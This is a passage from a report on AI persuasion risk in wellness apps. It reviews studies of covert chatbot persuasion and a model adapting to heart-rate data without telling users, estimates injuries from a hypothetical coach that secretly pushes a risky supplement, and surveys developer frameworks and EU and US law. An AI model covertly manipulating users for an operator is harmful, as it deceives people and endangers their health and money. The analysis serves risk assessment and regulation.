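Flagged stories did more harm per view, but few people saw them. A false claim about the vaccine lowered intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Flagged stories had 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 of the 233 million American users. Dividing 1.5 by 27 gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published figure. A single mainstream headline about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination had 54.9 million views.

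The total for unflagged stories is reported to two decimal places, but it is less certain than that. It depends on how the effects of several headlines add up in one reader, and it concerns intentions rather than behaviour. The researchers also estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical stories, but Allen calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

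Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing one piece of true or false information about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. This is consistent with the Facebook estimate, because a shift of 1.5 points is hard to detect in an experiment of ordinary size.

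The Facebook result suggests that a coaching app could do more damage with a mild recommendation to every user than with an outrageous one that few users see.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss an assigned subject, which guarantees exposure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects.

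The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when the subject fitted naturally.
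- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.07. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion, which could easily be due to chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

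Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the covert group to see the subject mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

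0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so limited reach accounts for about a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of five. One likely reason is that the covert messages said so little about the policy. The sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

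Timing may also have mattered. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a covert mention could be weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity for a covert mention in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10. These people were not a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive.

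The covert persuasion had a small commercial downside. People in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't use it detectably less during the eight weeks.

A determined company might change opinions more, since the researchers chose a restrained instruction and did not train the models to persuade. But the effect might also be smaller outside the study, because they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have fixed opinions. They measured only opinions, and cancelled a planned later survey because the effect was so small.

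### Is exposure scarce in a coaching app?

Hackenburg and colleagues also saw exposure as the likely obstacle to political persuasion, but it is much less of an obstacle for a weight-loss coaching app. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform, whereas users of a weight-loss app bring up weight almost every time they open it.

The app can also create its own opportunities to persuade users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes Flourish, a wellness app in which daily-life check-ins with an AI coach lead into recommended activities. An operator who wanted to promote a supplement could recommend it at that point, when users expect a recommendation.

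Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot that is closer to coaching. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. Among the 2,922 people who answered the survey that week, the slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign about basic income.

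After the researchers removed the instruction, that effect fell to 0.10 at three weeks and was no longer detectable at nine weeks (0.03). So a short burst of persuasion may not last, even when a model reaches everyone, but a coaching app could keep persuading people for more than a week.

A health chatbot can readily introduce subjects that users haven't mentioned. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11,666 visits to a Chinese public hospital, where randomly chosen patients were offered a chatbot to use before their appointments. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 59% of its replies.

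The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' caution about legal liability. Nobody had told the chatbot to cause harm, and fewer prescriptions may be good in a hospital system known for overprescribing.

When patients were offered the chatbot, the share of visits with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a starting rate of 87%, and the share with tests rose by 2.7 points. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and the researchers estimate that the prescription rate fell by about 27 points among those users. But nobody received a neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

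The 17% figure shows that exposure can fail at an earlier stage, when people never open the app. A company with a million registered users may have far fewer active ones. People who regularly open a coaching app have already passed that stage.

The operator of a coaching app also spends very little to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, with the cost of reaching people included, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a language model, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. People who want to lose weight, by contrast, come to the app on their own and may even pay for it.

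In a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o reported following its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). This figure can't be used as the "extra share" in the calculation, because people may have already planned to do what GPT-4o advised.

### The estimate for one million users

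The table gives a low, middle and high value for each quantity in the weight-loss example. "Exposed" means having a full conversation about the supplement, because a passing mention would probably have a much smaller effect.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 17% | 60% | 90% | Assumed. The low value is the hospital's take-up, and the middle is the share who saw any mention of basic income |
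| Extra share who buy | 0 | 1.3 points | 12.8 points | The low value is assumed. The middle comes from the supplement experiment and the high from a petition experiment, and it is an assumption that either applies to real sales |
| Share who keep taking it long enough to be at risk | 10% | 40% | 100% | Assumed |
| Chance of serious injury for each of them | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Assumed |

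The middle values give

1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.013 = 7,800 extra buyers

7,800 × 0.40 × 0.001 ≈ 3 serious injuries

The next table changes only the persuasive effect and keeps the other middle values.

| Extra share who buy | Extra buyers | Still taking it | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 points (bottom of the supplement experiment's interval) | 7,800 fewer | 3,120 fewer | 3 fewer |
| 1.3 points (its best estimate) | 7,800 | 3,120 | 3 |
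| 3.9 points (top of its interval) | 23,400 | 9,360 | 9 |
| 12.8 points (petition experiment) | 76,800 | 30,720 | 31 |

The negative row means the model would sell less than the one-sided reviews in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. The 1.3-point figure is also relative to those reviews, so it is already an estimate of uplift. It excludes sales the reviews would have produced, so the total harm from the operator's scheme could be larger than the harm the model adds.

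The petition figure needs a further deduction because its control group discussed a neutral subject. If we assume that an ordinary advertisement in the app would have won over 3% of users, the model's uplift falls from 12.8 points to 9.8, which means 58,800 extra buyers and about 24 injuries. This is still a high estimate because signing a petition, unlike buying a product, costs nothing.

When the persuasive effect is held at 1.3 points and the other quantities are varied one at a time, the estimate changes most with the assumed danger of the product, from less than one injury to 31. Raising the share of people who keep taking the supplement from 10% to 100% increases the estimate from one injury to eight, and raising exposure from 17% to 90% increases it from about one to five.

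The product's danger can matter as much as the strength of the persuasion. Making the supplement ten times as dangerous adds about as many injuries as replacing the supplement experiment's result with one as large as the petition result. If every quantity took its high value, the total would be about 1,150 injuries. That combination is unlikely, because doctors would probably notice a product that seriously injured one in every hundred people who kept taking it.

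The share of people who keep taking the supplement is mostly a guess. The middle value is below 50% because the chatbots' effect on intention in the HPV vaccine trial shrank by more than half within 45 days. But parents in that trial talked to the chatbot only once. A daily coach could keep more people taking the supplement by reminding them to take it and praising them when they did.

Some harm doesn't depend on continued use. If we assume the supplement costs £30, the 7,800 extra buyers in the middle case lose £234,000 in total, even if nobody gets ill.

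### Who the average leaves out

Multiplying averages assumes that the quantities are unrelated. The users who talk to the coach most may also be the most desperate to lose weight and the most easily injured, and if so, the calculation underestimates the harm.

Suppose that 2% of users have an illness that raises their risk of a serious injury to 1 in 20, and that everyone else's risk is 1 in 1,000. In the middle case, 62 of the 3,120 people who keep taking the supplement would have the illness. They would suffer about three serious injuries, about as many as everyone else combined. If they were also twice as likely as other users to be persuaded, they would suffer about two thirds of the injuries.

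Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Akbulut and colleagues left the targeting of vulnerable people to future research. In their pilot, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to stop promoting social media if a user showed any sign of distress. Both decisions protected participants, but as a result the evidence comes from the people least likely to be hurt. Averages alone would hide the problem even in a trial that admitted everyone, because only about 20 of every thousand participants would be such users.

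In the political petition experiments, the model increased signing mostly among existing supporters. Velez and colleagues tested almost the opposite, using a covert chatbot that argued against any view a participant held. Their small result is therefore a poor guide to a coach that encourages users further in a direction they have already chosen. No trial has measured whether people who want to diet are especially easy to push into dangerous dieting.

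Stopping a medicine takes little effort, and advice to stop could injure many people even if it rarely worked. The numbers in the following example are all assumptions. Suppose that 100,000 of the million users take a medicine they can't safely stop, and 60% of them discuss it with a hostile coach. If 1% of those stop on its advice, and one in 50 of those who stop comes to serious harm, then 600 people stop and 12 are seriously harmed. That is four times the middle estimate for the supplement, from a much smaller group of users.

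The hospital experiment is the closest evidence, but doctors there decided what to prescribe, whereas someone at home can skip a daily pill without a doctor's agreement. Prescriptions fell mainly among patients whose doctors said they were open to patients' views, and the effect faded in the following months. Access to the chatbot did not materially change whether patients bought their prescribed medicines. Patients with access did say they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered that survey.

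In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study, one man described giving up therapy and medication for anxiety after an AI companion helped him manage stress. A single account can't show how often this happens or whether stopping was a mistake for him.

Velez and colleagues found no sign that their chatbot's influence grew over eight weeks. People with the most openings in their earlier conversations had about 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest, but their views didn't change more. The effect was slightly larger among people with a recent opening, which suggests that a message just before a decision may have more influence than months of earlier hints.

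Other research on repeated use is also mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for advice daily for five days, and found that changes over time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel better in the moment than one that avoided it. The benefit shrank with repetition, and after a month there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. None of these experiments tested a model that pressed people towards the same harmful act for weeks.

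Covert persuasion moved people who trusted Velez and colleagues' platform by 0.06 standard deviations and people who did not by 0.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Verasight's *Americans only somewhat trust AI health advice*, an August 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans, found that 14% had high trust in AI recommendations for healthier living and 25% had none. People who choose an AI coach probably trust it more than the average person does, but no one has measured whether that trust makes them more likely to follow harmful health advice.

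### Data from the body

Coaching apps often collect heart rate, sleep and activity data from a watch. These data help the app give better advice, but they could also reveal when someone is tired or upset. One small experiment has tested whether such signals make a model more persuasive.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen to defend. In half the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone without mentioning the data.

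Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the version with body data 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about it halfway through, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. The disclosure always came at that point, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the drop. Across all the conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the data (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

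The experiment can't show whether the model inferred people's feelings correctly. The version with body data also had extra instructions, and it asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. In an earlier check, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The data therefore did change what the model wrote.

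The researchers used everyday topics, such as education and the cost of living, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. A watch also provides different signals from a headset that tracks pupils. Nobody has tested whether body data help a model persuade people to buy a supplement or stay on a diet longer. If these data doubled the 1.3-point effect on purchases, the middle estimate would rise from about three serious injuries to about six.

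## Do current risk evaluations and rules count persuasion?

Some evaluations and rules count persuasion, but developers mostly test for harm on a far larger scale than one dishonest coaching app would cause. Google and xAI assess their models for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. The EU bans some manipulative AI products. In the United States, the operator of the weight-loss app is most likely to be liable under ordinary advertising rules, which apply however persuasive the coach is.

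### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in the third version of its rules for severe risks. The newest version it lists is 3.1, from 17 April 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that a model crosses if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen through conversations with the model and be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. The framework does not name health, or any other subject, as a high-stakes context.

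Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 also added a lower tier for "significant but not severe" harm. Google defined this tier for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A coach that seriously injured a few people would therefore fall below Google's only manipulation threshold. Google leaves lesser harms to its other safety policies.

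Google sets an alert threshold below the main threshold to warn that a model may cross the main one before its next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the main one and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold, Google may simply adjust the alert threshold.

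Google can still release a model that crosses the main threshold, but only if its internal reviewers first accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers can consider how widely Google will release the model and whether rival models are equally capable but less well protected, in which case Google's release would add less risk.

Google also recommends protecting such a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Google recommends stricter security for models that could automate AI research but not for this kind, because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

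### Google's release tests

Google's release test of Gemini 3 Pro measured opinions, donations and petition signatures. Google instructed the model to persuade people and gave it a set of manipulative tactics it could use. It then compared people who talked to the model with people who read flashcards of common arguments on the same topic.

Google also counted manipulative tactics, but relied mainly on changes in opinion and behaviour to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Google's framework addresses outcome harm, not process harm. A model that constantly used fear tactics but never changed what people did would stay below the threshold.

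Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but Google found that it was far below the alert threshold. Google did not publish the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the model scored.

The test was also too small to measure modest changes in behaviour. The flashcard group had 189 people and the AI group had 421. If 12% of the flashcard group had donated, as in the policy experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, about 21% of the AI group would have had to donate for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The policy experiment, which was much larger, found a rise from 12% to 15%. Google's release test would probably have missed an effect of that size.

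Results on petitions and donations are weak evidence about health. The supplement experiment was separate research that Google DeepMind (2026) presents alongside the threshold as part of its work on manipulation. Independent testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. They found few overtly harmful replies, but a polite recommendation of a risky supplement would not look overtly harmful.

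Google still assesses manipulation separately. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes more than a dozen pages to it, including a section on independent testing. However, the chapter on whether safeguards against misuse work has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

All these assessments concern the model. Google repeats them for a later version only if that version's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. An operator can give an unchanged model new instructions without triggering another test.

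### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI once had the risk threshold that came closest to covering a hostile coach. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models' persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium, which meant it was roughly as persuasive as ordinary human writing.

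The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion instead through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

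A coaching app would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The middle estimate for the weight-loss app was about three serious injuries per million users. At that rate, the app would need more than 600 million users to cause 2,000 serious injuries. Even the most extreme combination of assumptions gave only about 1,150 injuries per million users.

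OpenAI tests its models on health with HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. The benchmark grades a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Because it grades what a model writes, it can't measure how many people would follow bad advice. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid customers from promoting disordered eating.

In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, Anthropic explained why it left persuasion out. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but did not think the ability was understood well enough to justify a commitment.

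It deals with health misuse mainly through its conditions for customers. The Usage Policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids medical misinformation and the promotion of disordered eating. It also sets extra requirements for products that give the public medical guidance, including review by a qualified professional, but exempts wellness advice on subjects such as sleep, stress, nutrition and exercise. The weight-loss coach would therefore not need professional review, although its operator would still break the policy by telling it to mislead people about the supplement's risks.

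Some tests in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, bear on what a model would do for a dishonest operator. A 2025 card has a section on excessive compliance with harmful instructions from operators, and the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how readily the model asserted something it knew to be false. These tests measure whether a model follows a harmful instruction, but not how many users it would persuade.

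| Developer | What it measures | Is health included? | What would trigger action on persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Manipulative tactics, changes in opinion, donations and petitions | Not in the Gemini 3 Pro release test | An alert threshold, with no published figure |
| OpenAI | Quality of health answers | Yes, but not persuasion | Nothing in the April 2025 framework |
| Anthropic | Compliance with harmful instructions | Mainly through rules for customers | Nothing in the October 2024 policy |

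xAI, the developer of Grok, also assesses manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups it with weapons and cyberattacks as a dual-use capability, meaning one that people can use for good or ill.

### Research by the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has helped produce some of the best evidence on persuasion. Its researchers worked on the contests between AI and expert persuaders reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June. They also ran the British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o.

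The institute has no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its persuasion studies measure how much people's opinions or actions change, but they don't set a level of change at which a developer or operator must act.

Strong results in experiments don't show that AI is already persuading people on a large scale. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of this outside studies. If that is right, regulators have a reason to look at what deployed products do as well as how models perform in tests.

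### The EU's code for model developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code requires signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, both of which are features of the weight-loss coach.

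Health messaging is harder to fit to the code's description of the target. A million dieters might count as a large population, but the code focuses mainly on harm to society, such as damage to democracy. It also covers large-scale harm to public health, so a developer could choose to test health persuasion. The code sets no score for persuasiveness. Developers set their own risk levels and decide what would make a risk unacceptable, although they must justify both to the EU's AI Office.

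The signatory would be the company that made the model. The operator of the weight-loss app only writes instructions for someone else's model, so it has no duties under this part of the code.

### The EU's ban on manipulative products

Article 5 of the AI Act does apply to operators, and it has been in force since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things are true:

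- the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect
- it appreciably weakens their ability to make an informed decision
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

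The European Commission's guidelines, issued the same month, count physical, psychological and financial injury as harm. Whether the harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise, and is likely to leave some of them seriously ill. Such a system could be illegal even if its provider did not intend the harm.

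The weight-loss coach conceals both its aim and the supplement's risk, so a regulator would have a good argument that its technique is deceptive. Showing significant harm would be harder. If one in a thousand regular users is seriously injured, lawyers could dispute whether injury is "reasonably likely". A customer who loses £30 on a harmless but useless supplement has probably not suffered significant harm.

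Of the rules here, only Article 5 makes persuasive effect part of the offence, since it requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Suppose the coach is as persuasive as the manipulative model in the supplement experiment, where 11.0% gave up money for a trial, compared with 9.7% of those who read the reviews. Then the coach would have persuaded only about 12% of its buyers (1.3 ÷ 11.0). A regulator could show that the coach changed decisions across the group but would struggle to show that it changed any particular customer's. The ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, which may make a violation easier to prove.

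The ban doesn't cover honest persuasion. The Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy, and ordinary lawful advertising is not automatically manipulative. A coach could therefore be legal even if it is more persuasive than one that is banned.

### Wellness product or medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from device regulation software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. In its general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA adds that it does not intend to enforce device rules against other low-risk wellness products, which may include those that help people with a chronic disease live well through healthy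 habits.

The line between a wellness product and a medical one depends mainly on what the company intends the product to do, which the FDA usually judges from the company's claims and marketing. An app that promises to help people manage their weight can be a wellness product, while one that promises to treat obesity or anorexia is making a medical claim. The weight-loss app would probably count as a wellness product and reach the public without FDA review.

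That classification does not depend on how persuasive the coach is. The FDA could treat two apps with the same marketing the same way even if one changed its users' behaviour ten times as much. However, if the operator told the coach to advise people to stop taking their medicines, and the FDA found those instructions, the agency could use them as evidence that the product was intended for medical purposes.

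Different rules apply to the supplement. The FDA does not approve supplements before they go on sale, but it can act against one that poses a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. If a seller claims that a supplement treats a disease, the FDA may also consider it an unapproved drug. The FDA could use these rules to remove the dangerous product, but the coach would still be free to recommend another.

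### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against the operator most directly. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, including claims or omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was injured, or that the coach was more persuasive than a leaflet.

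The operator could break this law in several ways. It could mislead people by leaving out a serious risk, or make health claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence, which under the FTC's December 2022 guidance on health products usually means randomised trials in people. It could also disguise advertising as independent advice, which the FTC has warned since 2015 can be deceptive. A coach would do this if it recommended its operator's supplement as though it were simply good for the user.

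Advertising law also covers paltering, because the FTC judges an ad by the overall impression it gives. A coach that mentioned only the supplement's successful trial could be deceptive even if every sentence was accurate. If the coach quoted invented customers, the operator might also break the FTC's rule against fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024.

European rules on supplements are stricter in one respect, because both the EU and Britain ban health claims that mention how much weight people will lose or how quickly. A coach that made such a promise to sell the supplement would break the rule even if the promise was true.

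The evidence is hard to find because a coach can make a different claim in each private conversation, whereas a television advertisement is the same for everyone. Investigators would need the chat records or the coach's standing instructions, and they may not know to ask for them until a user or an employee complains.

### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Several US states passed laws on health chatbots in 2025. Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada passed a similar ban on AI that provides mental healthcare. An AI weight-loss coach would probably fall outside both bans unless it claimed to treat a condition such as binge eating.

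Utah's law comes closest to covering the weight-loss app's business model. In Utah, a mental health chatbot may not advertise a product in a conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any related business relationship. The company also may not use what a person tells the chatbot to choose which advertisements to show them. These rules would forbid most of the app operator's scheme, but they apply only to chatbots that offer mental health therapy or that a reasonable person would expect to provide it.

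California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A friendly coach that remembers its users might qualify. Its operator would then need procedures for dealing with suicidal users and, if users could mistake the coach for a person, would have to make clear that it was an AI. The law does not require the operator to disclose that it profits from the supplement. Another California law prohibits AI products from implying that they have a medical licence, but this coach does not need to imply that it has one.

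### The rules applied to the weight-loss app

| Rule | Would it reach the operator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation threshold | No | It judges Google's models, and only for severe harm |
| EU Code of Practice | No | It applies to the model's developer |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Possibly | The steering is hidden, but significant harm may be hard to show |
| FDA rules on devices | Probably not | The app claims only to help people manage their weight |
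| FDA rules on supplements | Yes, if it sells a product that is dangerous enough | They concern the product, not the conversation |
| FTC rules on deception | Yes | The coach conceals a risk and disguises a sales pitch |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Probably not | Users don't expect therapy |
| California's companion chatbot law | Possibly | It requires disclosure of the AI, not of the profit motive |

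The operator's contract with the model's developer may also forbid the scheme. The developer could close the operator's account, but it would first have to notice a problem among conversations that mostly contain sound advice.

A coach might instead sell nothing and praise users for eating less and less, perhaps because the operator earns more when they keep opening the app. The FDA would then have no supplement to remove, and the FTC might have no false claim to challenge. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it has to show that they cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. In Europe, Article 5 might fit this case better than the supplement case, because an eating disorder is clearly a significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the praise was manipulative and changed what people ate.

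## Should persuasive strength count when a wellness deployment is assessed?

Persuasive strength should count, mainly as a reason to add safeguards. It is a poor pass-or-fail test because it depends on the operator's instructions as well as the model, and because a good wellness coach also needs to be persuasive. An assessor should first look at what the coach is trying to get people to do and how dangerous that is, since both are usually easier to check.

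### Arguments for counting it

Most safety tests check only whether a model will write a harmful message, but the message causes physical harm only if someone acts on it. A closer reading of the text doesn't show how likely that is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied four existing methods for judging manipulation, deception or persuasion to 1,035 conversations between people and AI, then compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Almost all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was an overall rating of persuasiveness, at 0.14. A reviewer who counts manipulative sentences therefore learns little about how many people a wellness coach will influence.

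Manipulation is a process harm even when it fails, so an assessor has reason to count manipulative tactics as well. But counting them can't replace estimating how many people will act on the messages.

Companies also build coaching products to motivate people, so influence is their purpose. An operator that advertises a coach as changing people's habits can hardly tell an assessor that the coach's influence is negligible. The advertising may overstate the effect, but the weak results from gentle exercise coaches are a poor guide to how persuasive a coach that sells a product would be.

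A persuasion test for a wellness product has to involve the kind of act that the product could lead to. Akbulut and colleagues found that none of their three subjects was a good guide to the other two, so a developer can't test persuasion only on politics and apply the result everywhere. Health showed the smallest effects, but that ranking depended heavily on what the control groups read, so a political result isn't a safe overestimate for health. A single health score wouldn't be enough either, because buying an unfamiliar supplement is so different from stopping a familiar medicine.

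### Arguments against

The average effects are small, and the effect on purchases in the supplement experiment may have been zero. In the estimate for a million users, the supplement's danger mattered about as much as the strength of the persuasion. An assessor with only one week for the weight-loss app should therefore spend it finding out what the supplement does to people. Persuasion should still be the second thing to check, because even a small effect matters across a million users, and nobody can tell that an effect is small without measuring it.

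A harder objection is that the model would seem to add no harm if a human copywriter could sell just as many supplements. The evidence is consistent with this, since the newest models no longer outperformed coached debaters when limited to human speed and length.

Uplift also depends on cost. Suppose human salespeople were exactly as persuasive as the coach. The middle estimate for the weight-loss app had 600,000 users discussing the supplement. If each of them had one 14-minute conversation, as in the contests between AI and experts, the salespeople would need

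600,000 × 14 ÷ 60 = 140,000 hours

Hiring people to hold these conversations, at an assumed £12 an hour, would cost about £1.7 million and bring in only £234,000 of extra sales. A model can hold the same conversations far more cheaply, so it could make the scheme profitable even if it were no more persuasive than a person. The fair comparison is with what else the operator could have done for the same money, such as running an ordinary advertisement or posting fake reviews.

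The same persuasive strength can also help people quit smoking. If a coach raised the share who quit by 1.3 percentage points, 1,300 more of every 100,000 smokers would quit. A limit on persuasive strength could prevent that. An assessor should therefore always consider what the coach is using its persuasive strength for before counting it against the product.

Refusals and accuracy rules might protect more people than any persuasion score. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but Costello and colleagues could show this only because they measured people's beliefs. An AI wellness coach that leaves out a side effect could also pass both a refusal test and a fact-check.

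In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could use their methods to make manipulation more effective. This risk is a reason to keep the most effective wordings private. It is a weaker reason to withhold scores, because a company that sells online can already test its wording on customers.

### Four ways to use the measure

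| Use | What the assessor does | Result for the weight-loss app |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the model | Restricts any model that scores above a limit | The app passes if its model passed, whatever the operator tells the coach |
| Multiplier in a risk score | Multiplies exposure, persuasive effect, continued use and danger | About three serious injuries per million users, with a range from none to nine for the persuasive effect alone |
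| Trigger for safeguards | Requires extra checks and protections if the coach is persuasive | The assessor examines the coach's instructions and may find the hidden promotion |
| Not at all | Looks only at the aim, the content and the product's danger | The assessor stops the app if they find the hidden instructions and the supplement's risk |

A limit on persuasive strength makes most sense for a model so persuasive that it would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. It is too crude a test for ordinary wellness products. In the supplement experiment, Gemini 3 Pro persuaded many more people to switch when its instructions told it to manipulate them. If the limit fell between the results with and without those instructions, the same model would pass or fail depending on how the tester wrote them. A limit low enough to stop the weight-loss coach might also stop a coach that helps smokers quit.

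A multiplier matches the way harm arises, and the assessor has to state every assumption. But a small test will often find no significant effect, and an assessor who then enters zero will make any product look safe. To avoid this, the assessor could use the top of the confidence interval, which would triple the estimated injuries for the weight-loss app. An operator who wanted a lower score would then have a reason to pay for a larger test.

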